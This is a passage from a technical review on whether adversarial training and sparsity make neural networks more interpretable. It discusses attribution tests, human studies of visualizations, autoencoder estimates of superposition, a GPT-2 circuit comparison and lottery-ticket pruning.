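| L1, budget 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Group, 0.10 | 50.1% | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

The smallest L1 budget improved all three measures. Larger budgets made the gradients even sparser, but the ranking of pixels got worse and accuracy fell by up to 10 points. Sparsity alone is therefore not a good measure of explanation quality, since a gradient can become sparse by leaving out pixels that matter.

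In another experiment, Gong and colleagues penalized the attacker less for changing pixels where bird experts had not looked when identifying a species. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient and in the experts' gaze maps rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Training can therefore steer the gradient toward a chosen region, but because the training directly rewarded this overlap, it is weak evidence that the network identifies birds the way experts do.

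The equivalence between attacks and penalties has limits in practice. The error of the linear approximation can grow with the square of the perturbation's length, so the argument is weakest for large budgets. For the L1 version, multi-step attacks gave less sparse gradients than one-step attacks, which follow the linear approximation exactly. When Gong and colleagues added the gradient penalties directly to the loss instead of using attacks, the gradients did not show the intended structure. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing such a loss, so the attack seems to matter as a training method even where the formulas match.

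### From sparsity to robustness

The formula for the worst-case margin also predicts that sparse weights should make a classifier more robust to L∞ attacks, as long as the clean margin stays about the same. Galloway and colleagues retested a logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to separate threes from sevens in MNIST. The original misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.25. A strong L1 penalty without adversarial training cut the error under attack to 43%, and an L2 penalty cut it to 64%. Both penalties raised the clean error to about 4%. Galloway and colleagues still prefer the L2 penalty, and caution that a good result against one attack may not carry over to others.

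In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) put the sparsity in a fixed first layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes an image as a small set of weighted sums of its pixels, chosen to preserve as much of the variation among images as possible. Sparse PCA also requires most of the weights in each sum to be zero, and on MNIST about 5% of the weights were nonzero. Steunou and colleagues fed 100 to 200 of these sums into a small ReLU network and trained it normally.

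For a linear classifier with weights *u* on top of the sums, and *W* for the matrix of weights that defines them, no L∞ perturbation can change a correct answer if

$$\text{clean margin} \;>\; \varepsilon\,\|W^\top u\|_1$$

This is the earlier formula with *W*ᵀ*u* as the weight vector. Suppose each row of *W* has length 1, as in Steunou and colleagues' definitions. The L1 norm of a row can then be as high as 28 with 784 nonzero weights, but at most about 6.2 with 39.

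On MNIST, accuracy under a one-step L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. With a budget of 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was even larger under multi-step attacks. Sparse PCA also did better at telling airplanes from frogs in grayscale CIFAR-10 images. But its advantage was slight under an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

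The guarantee does not cover the ReLU networks in these experiments, and it depends on the clean margin, which sparsity could also reduce. The theory is weaker still for L2 attacks. Sparse PCA also had an advantage against these attacks, which Steunou and colleagues attribute to a smaller bound on how far *W* can stretch a perturbation. But the rows of ordinary PCA are perpendicular and have length 1, so its bound is already 1, and no matrix with rows of that length can have a lower one. The L2 advantage must therefore have another cause, such as larger margins or a different scaling of the sparse components.

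## Whether people understand robust and sparse networks better

A sparse gradient or a crisp feature visualization can look convincing but misrepresent the network. Researchers can check it by building a task where they already know which inputs matter, or by asking people to use it to predict something about the network.

### Tasks with a known right answer

In biology, researchers can create tasks with known answers by writing artificial DNA or protein sequences and choosing which part determines the label. In DNA, that part is often a motif, a short pattern with a biological function. In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained networks on synthetic sequences and tested how well attribution methods identified the parts that determined the labels. Deeper networks generalized better but gave less interpretable attributions. Adversarial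 training, random noise in the training data and regularization all improved the attributions significantly, especially when the dataset was small.

In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023) measured the size of such improvements with artificial proteins. Each protein was a chain of 40 amino acids. In one task, the label depended on whether the chain contained an unbroken run of at least six amino acids from a particular group. Every chain also contained a decoy, which mixed amino acids from this group with others and did not affect the label. The researchers required each network to reach close to 100% accuracy and to do equally well when they removed the decoy.

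They then ranked the 40 positions by their attributions and counted how many of the top positions belonged to the run. If the run has six amino acids and three of the top six positions fall inside it, the precision is 0.5, compared with about 0.15 for a random ranking. The table gives the range of average scores over three tasks of this kind. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and weight decay penalizes the squared weights.

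| Training | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41–0.45 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Dropout | 0.32–0.39 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45–0.52 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.79–0.82 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Adversarial training made the plain gradient almost perfectly accurate. But integrated gradients already worked well on the ordinary networks, which had learned the right rule and did not need the decoy. In this experiment, adversarial training therefore seems to have corrected the explanation more than the network, which fits the view that it mainly cleans up input gradients. The result also shows that an ordinary network's noisy gradient does not always reflect what the network relies on.

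A gradient can mislead here partly because it describes tiny changes, while each position in a real sequence holds one whole amino acid. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* addresses a related problem with DNA. Four numbers encode each position, one per base, with 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others. They always add up to 1, so raising all four equally is impossible. Subtracting the average of the gradient's four values from each value removes the part that describes this impossible change, without changing the network. For example, a gradient of (5, 5, 5, 6) becomes (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75). In synthetic data, much of the apparent noise around the motifs occurred where the impossible part was large, and the motifs usually looked cleaner after the correction.

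Adebayo and colleagues report that adversarial training lowers performance on real data in this field too. Gaussian noise gave most of the benefit without that loss. They found no meaningful benefit from dropout or weight decay, whereas Koo and colleagues list regularization among the methods that help. These findings may differ because Adebayo and colleagues tested only networks that had already learned the right rule. When data are scarce, regularization could also improve explanations by helping the network learn the right motif.

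Some evidence also comes from text. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (2024) reports that adversarial training made explanations more plausible in automated medical coding, where a language model assigns standard codes to patient records. An explanation is plausible if it points to the words a person would choose as evidence, even if the model used different ones.

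### Whether people recognize what a layer preserves

Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye that images rebuilt from a robust network's activations resembled the originals. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested the same idea with human subjects in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in one layer as a particular photograph or sound. Feather and colleagues made metamers much as Engstrom and colleagues had rebuilt images, but always started from random noise. Later layers work only from these activations, so the network also gives the metamer and the original the same class.

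Feather and colleagues tested ten networks without adversarial training, five of them pretrained on larger datasets. About 20 people in each experiment assigned images to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People recognized metamers from the early layers, but their accuracy fell for later layers and was close to chance for the final layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although the networks still classified them as well as they did real photographs.

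People recognized metamers significantly more often when the metamers came from adversarially trained networks, and this held for all five such networks in the main comparison. But metamers from late layers were still harder to recognize than natural images, and because people chose among only 16 categories, they could get some answers right even for badly distorted pictures. Adversarial training also generally made metamers easier to recognize in similar experiments with networks that recognize spoken words.

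Feather and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Training with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not give the same benefit. This does not contradict Kaur and colleagues, who got clean gradients by training with noise, because their noise was obvious to the eye, while perturbations as small as Feather and colleagues' are barely visible. Feather and colleagues also forced the metamers of an ordinary network to be smooth. People then recognized them more often, but still less often than metamers from an adversarially trained network, so smoothing alone does not reproduce the effect.

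Other networks also recognized the metamers of robust networks more often than those of ordinary networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the quirks specific to one network. Nakkiran gives a similar account of adversarial examples that fool only the network they target. Removing these quirks could make images easier for people to recognize even if the network's useful features stay the same.

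Greater robustness, meaning higher accuracy under attack, did not reliably make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks whose robustness came from their design. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the size of its internal images, and the other began with filters modeled on the visual cortex. The two networks were about equally robust, but people recognized the first network's metamers far more often.

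Recognizing a metamer is also much easier than understanding a network. A layer that copied its input would pass the test, because its metamers would be identical to the original photographs. The test can show that a layer discards information people need, but not how the layer computes anything.

### Matching images to neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues studied something closer to individual neurons. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks. In convolutional networks, a unit was a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image.

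When people worked from feature visualizations, they did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on every other network except GoogLeNet. Researchers developed most visualization techniques for GoogLeNet, an older network, so the robust network did well with a method tuned for a different design. Real photographs were more helpful than visualizations, and with them people scored about 80% on all the networks.

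Even that 80% overstates how well people understood the units. In the standard task, people chose between two photographs, one from those that activated the unit most in all of ImageNet and one from those that activated it least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations, performance dropped sharply. People could often recognize what activated a unit most strongly but had much more trouble predicting its response to an ordinary image.

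The test also doesn't measure how many meanings a unit has. Suppose a unit responds strongly to dogs and cars, and its nine reference photographs include both. A person shown new photographs of a dog and an empty beach will correctly choose the dog. The similar scores with photographs are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training leaves the number of meanings unchanged, and they do not support the claim that it reduces that number. The comparison also involves only one robust network and its ordinary counterpart.

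Geirhos and colleagues warn in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualizations can be misleading even when they are easy to read. The image that activates a neuron most strongly may be nothing like the photographs the network normally receives. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 1 for dogs and 10 for a checkered pattern that never occurs in photographs. The visualization will show the pattern, even though the neuron responds only to dogs in real photographs.

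Adversarial training does not rule this out, because it controls the network's response only near the training images, and the search for a visualization can move much further from them. A safer approach is to compare each visualization with the real photographs that activate the neuron, as Engstrom and colleagues did, though even this comparison can miss the neuron's weaker responses.

### Predicting and debugging a network

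Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, came closest to testing adversarial training and sparsity together. They took trained networks, some ordinary and some robust, and replaced only the last layer. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, this layer computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 neurons, which requires about two million weights. Wong and colleagues call these neurons deep features. They trained a new last layer on the same features with an elastic net penalty on its weights *β*:

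$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\Big)$$

The L1 part sets most weights to zero. The L2 part tends to spread weight across closely related features, so the choice among them is less arbitrary. *λ* controls the strength of the whole penalty, and *α* controls the balance between the two parts. With a suitable *λ*, an accurate ImageNet classifier needed only 20 to 30 features per class.

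Wong and colleagues then measured how much of the network's accuracy depended on the ten features with the largest weights for each class.

| Features from | Last layer | All features | Top ten only | All except top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary network | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust network | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
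| Robust network | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

Replacing the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in both networks. The top ten features then accounted for nearly all of the accuracy in the ordinary network, but much less of it in the robust one. A list of ten features is therefore a less complete explanation of the robust network, even if each feature is easier to visualize. Part of this difference may come from the choice of *λ*. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer within 5% of the best accuracy, which can leave different numbers of features in different networks.

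The next experiment tested whether people could predict the network's behavior. Each person saw visualizations of five features that the last layer used for one class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. The person then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. An answer was correct if the network gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class, even if the photograph showed something else. Over 1,000 tasks for each layer, people were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

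This is better evidence of understanding than a rating, because people had to predict what the network would do and could not rely on knowing the class. The dense and sparse layers also used the same features, so the improvement came from the last layer. Some of the improvement arose because the five features people saw were a substantial part of an explanation with 20 to 30 features but a tiny part of one with 2,048. Being able to see more of the explanation is also the practical advantage of a sparse layer, since nobody can look through 2,048 features for every class.

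How much adversarial training contributes is less clear, because the scores of 63% and 36% compare a sparse layer with a dense one. Wong and colleagues used visualizations from adversarially trained networks for their main illustrations because those from ordinary networks are often hard to read. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need to repeat the task with all four combinations of ordinary or robust features and dense or sparse layers.

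The sparse layers also helped people find faults. Wong and colleagues tested a language model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. With a sparse last layer, the word lists for its features showed that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly. The sparse version changed its answer for 74% of them. The original dense version also classified 62% of the altered comments as harmless, so it had the same fault.

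Another test used ImageNet photographs that the sparse version had misclassified. Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of its mistakes. Wong and colleagues showed people each photograph with visualizations of the most active feature for the wrong class and for the right one, without naming either class. People said the wrong class's feature was present in 71% of the photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. They also considered it a better match than the right class's feature 60% of the time. Many mistakes therefore came from patterns that people could see in the photographs.

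These tests cover only the last step of the computation. The features still come from dozens of dense layers, and each feature may be polysemantic. A sparse last layer makes it easier to see which features the network combines, but not how it detects them.

### Trust compared with understanding

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the activations in an early layer. In their experiment, 65 participants rated attribution maps from the networks with blurring as more sufficient and trustworthy.

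Bhusal and colleagues added the blurring because adversarial training made explanations less stable relative to the network's output, so an explanation could change considerably even when the class scores barely moved. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the plain gradient sparser, raising its Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74, but it also raised the instability score from 11.0 to 13.1. Blurring lowered that score to 11.8 and kept nearly all the sparsity. On CIFAR-10, blurring made almost no difference to the plain gradient's instability, which was 2.33 with ordinary training, 2.55 with adversarial training and 2.54 with blurring added.

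Higher ratings do not show that people could predict the networks' answers or find their mistakes. They are also weak evidence that a network deserves trust. On ImageNette, the network with blurring classified 66.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.3% for the ordinary one, so a person who prefers the clearer maps could trust the less accurate network.

### Which kinds of interpretability have been tested

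The most direct tests have been of feature visualizations, which are more useful when they come from robust networks. Input gradients have passed tests where the correct answer was known, at least for artificial proteins and DNA, but the experiment with human subjects measured only the subjects' opinions.

For adversarial training, the evidence on whether neurons have a single meaning comes from one robust network, which showed no clear advantage with real photographs. For activation sparsity, it comes from the quick blinded ratings that favored the SoLU models. For weight sparsity, the main study of individual connections used automated explanations and scores instead of human judgment.

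The evidence that people can understand the small circuits in sparse networks comes mainly from the researchers who found and inspected them. Gao and colleagues provided a valuable exception by correctly predicting mistakes in counting brackets, although they already knew the circuit well. In an experiment like that of Wong and colleagues, researchers could give outsiders a circuit from a sparse or a dense network and ask them to predict the full network's answers on new inputs.

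## Whether adversarial training reduces superposition in trained networks

Adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but its effect is harder to measure in trained networks, where the features are unknown. The sum of squared weights, which works as a score in toy models, is also unreliable here. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged but quadruples the first layer's score. Researchers therefore estimate superposition indirectly, with sparse autoencoders. Two such studies seem to disagree. One found signs of less superposition in robust networks, while the other found that adversarial training sometimes increases it.

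### Reconstruction error in ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared ResNet-18 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1, 3 and 5. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of each network's four main stages, with eight times as many directions as the stage has channels. In the main comparison, an autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. They standardized each network's activations because their distribution varied slightly with the training budget.

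At each of the three limits, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. A layer with more superposition has more features for the autoencoder to learn, more of them are active on any one image, and the overlap between features makes them easier to confuse. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change in a network that would lower the error.

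An autoencoder's error can also fall after adversarial training without any change in superposition. Suppose a layer gives each of 100 features its own neuron, so it has no superposition. If each image contains 40 of these features, an autoencoder limited to 32 directions per image has to leave some out. If adversarial training reduces the number of features per image to 20, the error can fall to zero, even though the layer still has no superposition. This explanation is plausible because robust networks ignore some of the patterns that ordinary networks use.

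The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, which match a ResNet-50. The last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels, as Stevinson and colleagues note. The mismatch leaves some doubt about which design the autoencoders analyzed, but it does not undermine a comparison among networks of the same design.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether attacks activate more features, as would be expected if attacks work by exploiting many overlaps at once. The table gives the average number of active directions over 100,000 images.

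| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD multiplied the number of active directions by 2.8, while the one-step attack increased it by only 2%. In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected an error in their plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The paper's text still describes a peak increase of 2 to 4 times, depending on the attack, so the table is safer to rely on.

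These counts fit the idea that strong attacks work through many features, but they are not evidence about the effect of adversarial training. There is also no comparison with random noise of the same size, which might activate extra directions because the images are unfamiliar. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are proxies. They point out that nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't tell how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

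### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues used a different measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. After training an autoencoder on a layer, they add up the strength of each direction over many inputs and divide by the total for all directions. This gives each direction a share *p*ᵢ. The number of effective features *F* is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons *N* gives the measure of superposition:

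$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) \qquad\quad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four directions each have a share of 25%, *F* is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, *ψ* would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues count any *ψ* above 1 as superposition. Rare or weak directions add little to *F*, so it is less sensitive to stray directions than a plain count. But *F* can rise from 2.6 to 4 without any new features if the network starts using the same four directions more evenly.

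In toy models that represent 20 features with 5 neurons, the values of *ψ* from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. But the feature count *F* depends on the autoencoder's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, *F* keeps growing as the autoencoder gets larger, because the autoencoder splits features into finer ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating *F* as a literal number of features.

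They used PGD to train fully connected networks (MLPs), small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two to ten classes. They varied the width from 8 to 512 neurons in MLPs with one hidden layer, from 8 to 64 filters in similar convolutional networks, and from a quarter to twice the normal width in ResNet-18. Each autoencoder had four times as many directions as the layer had neurons or channels. They measured *F* on clean images and on images attacked with the same budget as in training.

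With two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice its value under ordinary training. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. With three classes, the number often rose at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and fell below its starting value at 0.3.

The effect of adversarial training also depended on network width. Among the MNIST networks with one hidden layer, those with only 8 neurons or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest. At a quarter of the normal width, the growth in the deepest layers disappeared.

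Bereska and colleagues summarized these results with a slope for each network, the change in *F* per unit of budget divided by *F* after ordinary training. A slope of −1 means that a budget of 0.3 lowers the number of effective features by 30%. The table shows how the slope varies with the task and the network.

| Difference between networks | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| One step up in number of classes (2, 3, 5, 10) | −0.745 ± 0.122 |
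| Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST | −1.467 ± 0.156 |
| One unit of log width, single-layer networks on MNIST | +0.220 ± 0.037 |
| One unit of log width, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 |

At a budget of 0.3, one step up in the number of classes lowers *F* by about 22% of its original value. The evidence for the difference between the two datasets is weaker than the stated error suggests, because the reported significance test (*t* = −2.4, *p* = 0.047) implies an error of about 0.6. The slopes for ResNet-18 are much larger, presumably because attacks on CIFAR-10 use much smaller budgets. The double-width network has a slope of nearly 80, which at a budget of 8/255 would add about 2.5 times the original number of features. The ResNet-18 trend comes from only four widths.

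Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard the task is relative to the network's size. In what they call the abundance regime, the task is simple or the network is large, so the network has room for additional features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, and the network becomes robust by dropping features.

The loss of features under scarcity matches toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes one toy experiment in which 70 of 100 features were 30 times weaker than the rest, and adversarial training dropped exactly those 70. The gain in features under abundance is harder to explain. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the additional features are defensive, but their measure counts features without identifying them. They also have no explanation for some other results, such as MLPs losing the most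 features in their first layer and convolutional networks in their second.

### Whether the two results conflict

Task difficulty could explain the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis studied networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, which is probably hard enough to put a ResNet-18 in the scarcity regime. The ResNet-18s that gained features had only ten classes to separate. However, there is no independent way to tell which regime a network is in, so almost any result could be assigned to either one afterward. A real test would require predicting the direction of the change for a new task before measuring it.

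The two measures can also give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a layer represents 20 equally common features and each image contains 10 of them. After adversarial training, it represents 40 features and each image contains 5. The number of effective features doubles, which indicates more superposition. But an autoencoder limited to 8 directions at a time can now represent every feature in an image, so its reconstruction error falls, which indicates less superposition.

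Some of the change in *F* could come from the scale of the activations. Bereska and colleagues gave the sparsity penalty in their autoencoders a weight of 0.1. For a single direction of length 1, this lowers every strength by 0.05 and sets anything below 0.05 to zero. A feature with a strength of 0.2 would be counted, but if adversarial training shrank all activations to a fifth of their size, its strength would fall to 0.04 and it would no longer be counted, even though the network still represented it. Gorton and Lewis largely avoided this problem by standardizing their activations, but Bereska and colleagues do not list standardization among their settings.

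Part of a positive slope might also reflect the images rather than the network, since Gorton and Lewis found that PGD can activate many extra directions. Bereska and colleagues calculated the slopes from the combined counts for clean and attacked images, and the attacks became stronger as the training budget increased. They report that the gap between the clean and attacked counts was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.

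The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but they don't settle whether adversarial training separates features in real networks, because neither measured how much the feature directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable when *F* is larger than the number of neurons, but *F* does not show how much there is or whether an attacker can use it. Bereska and colleagues' results count against the claim that adversarial training always leaves a network with fewer features, and make it less likely that robust networks are easier to interpret only because they represent less.

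### The objection from network width

Research on network design has led to an objection to the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable. A narrow layer has fewer neurons to store the same information, so it should need more superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* and found that deep and narrow networks were more robust for the same amount of computation, with a best depth-to-width ratio of 7:3. Applying their design rule to standard wide networks raised robust accuracy by about two percentage points with half as many weights. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing either depth or width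 can improve robustness, with width reduction slightly more effective.

One objection is that a deep, narrow network need not have more superposition than a shallow, wide one if both have the same total number of neurons and learn the same features. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 neurons and learn 600 features, but one has ten layers of 100 neurons and the other has five layers of 200. If each feature appears in only one layer, both networks have 0.6 features per neuron. But if every layer has to carry all 600 features, the narrow network has 6 per neuron and the wide one has 3. The objection is therefore weaker the more information the layers share. Residual networks, the type that Huang and colleagues studied, have connections that skip layers and pass information forward, so their layers probably share a good deal of it.

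The objection is also weaker because all the networks in this comparison were adversarially trained. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to remove features from narrow networks and add them to wide ones, so a narrow network could have less superposition afterward than its width suggests. Huang and colleagues compared accuracy under attack and did not measure superposition. Depth could also make a network more robust for reasons unrelated to superposition.

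The finding still counts against the view that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, because packing information into fewer neurons per layer did not make these networks less robust. It counts less against the more modest claim by Stevinson and colleagues that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It also has little bearing on whether adversarial training reduces superposition, since that could happen even if most vulnerability had other causes.

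### Evidence from a language model

Elimadi (2026) made similar measurements on an adversarially trained language model in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Starting from GPT-2 Small, Elimadi trained one copy normally and another adversarially on the same billion tokens of text. A word can't change slightly the way a pixel can, so the attack altered the tokens' embeddings by up to 10% of their average length. Half of the adversarial copy's loss came from attacked text. After training, an attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the normal copy and by 0.36 in the adversarial one.

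Elimadi then trained autoencoders on one layer of each model, with 12,288 directions and an average of 32 active per token. The average squared error was 1.160 for the ordinary model and 1.129 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. The reduction is small but well outside the variation among three autoencoders trained with different random seeds. But among six adversarially trained models, the most robust one did not have the lowest error.

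The difference was larger on a task that both models did almost perfectly. Given a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the model has to continue with "Anna". In the robust model, 1,196 directions were active at the relevant positions in at least one test sentence, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary model. On a second task, comparing years, the reduction was 36%, but the robust model also did clearly worse. Losing features could be part of the reason.

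These results resemble those of Gorton and Lewis and have the same weakness. Elimadi warns that a low autoencoder error is not enough to show that a model's computation is simpler, so Elimadi also measured, without autoencoders, how quickly the variation in a layer's activations falls off from the direction with the most variation to the direction with the least. It fell off faster in the robust models, with a decay exponent of 0.987 in the most robust one and 0.923 in the ordinary one.

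This shows that the difference does not come only from the autoencoders, but more concentrated activations do not necessarily have less superposition. They could have more, because features that share fewer effective dimensions have to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found a case like this in vision transformers. When they raised the penalty on squared weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6. The overlaps between the class vectors then predicted how attacks affected other classes much better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. Concentration could also lower an autoencoder's error without reducing superposition, and Gorton and Lewis could not think of a change that would do this.

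Elimadi also compared the sizes of the two models' circuits for the name task. The method ranks all 32,491 connections between attention heads and MLP layers, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and gives the rest the values they would have if the names were swapped. A circuit's score is 0 if it does no better than a model with every value swapped, and 1 if it does as well as the full model. The table shows the smallest tested circuit that reached each score.

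| Score | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit is much smaller only when the score has to be high. The fourfold difference at 0.90 is fragile, because with 1,000 connections the robust model scored 0.91 and the ordinary model 0.87, and the ordinary model reached 0.89 with 2,000. The difference at 0.95 is more convincing, although the robust model's score fell back to 0.92 with 4,000 connections. All six adversarially trained models needed fewer connections than the ordinary one at both levels. So did a robust model trained on different text, compared with its own ordinary counterpart. But each circuit comes from a single run on 200 sentences, and Elimadi did not measure how much the results would vary if the ordinary model were retrained.

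This is the most direct evidence so far that adversarial training can make circuits smaller in a language model. It does not show that less superposition is the cause, because Elimadi did not measure overlaps between features. The study also did not have people try to understand the circuits. Even a circuit with 1,000 connections is far larger than Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit, which has nine.

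### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would have to measure the overlaps directly. The last layer of an image classifier is the easiest place to start, because its weights contain one direction for each class. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 such directions in 512 dimensions, and researchers could calculate their overlaps in ordinary and robust networks without an autoencoder. Some overlap is unavoidable with that many directions, but the minimum root mean square cosine similarity is only about 0.03. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on these arrangements to future work. Measuring the last layer would not show whether adversarial training reduces superposition in hidden layers.

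Researchers could test hidden layers with images built from a known list of several hundred small patterns. They could estimate the direction that represents each pattern by adding only that pattern to many images and averaging the change in a layer's activations, then calculate how much the directions overlap. They would train networks of several widths on easy and hard labels, once normally, once adversarially and once with random noise, and measure all of them on the same clean images.

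If adversarial training reduced the overlaps among the patterns a network still represents, at every network width and level of task difficulty, the claim that it separates features would be right. If it did so only in narrow networks or on hard tasks, the two regimes of Bereska and colleagues would explain the results better. If the overlaps stayed the same while the number of patterns changed, adversarial training would be selecting features without separating them. Researchers could also use the same networks to test whether reconstruction error or the number of effective features is a better guide to the overlaps, then apply the better measure to networks trained on real photographs.

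Bereska and colleagues propose training a single autoencoder on both an ordinary and a robust network, so that the two share one list of directions. This would show whether the additional features in the abundance regime are variants of old ones or replacements for them. They also suggest reducing superposition through the network's design, for example with softmax linear units, and then testing whether the network becomes more robust. Gorton and Lewis could test this causal direction only in toy models.

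## Whether removing weights is enough to make a network understandable

Gao and colleagues found small circuits in transformers whose weights were sparse for at least half of training. Pruning takes less compute to produce a network with few weights, because it removes weights from an ordinary trained network. If few connections are enough to make a network understandable, a pruned network should be easier to understand than the dense one it came from. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, and in most tests pruning made little difference.

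### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

The most common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, since they usually contribute least to a neuron's sum. Accuracy drops at first, so researchers retrain what is left. Ordinary fine-tuning continues for a short time from the values that the surviving weights already have. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, sent the surviving weights back to their starting values instead:

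1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network fully.
3. Set a fixed share of the remaining weights, the smallest ones, permanently to zero.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in the saved copy.
5. Retrain, and repeat from the third step until the network is sparse enough.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 16.8% are left after eight rounds and 10.7% after ten. Removing the same number in one round takes less computation, but Frankle and Carbin found that several rounds gave smaller networks with full accuracy. Their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 stayed more accurate than the originals until about 2% of the weights remained. When they kept the same connections but gave them new random starting weights, the networks lost accuracy sooner. They concluded that a large random network contains small subnetworks whose starting weights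 happen to suit training, which they compared to winning lottery tickets.

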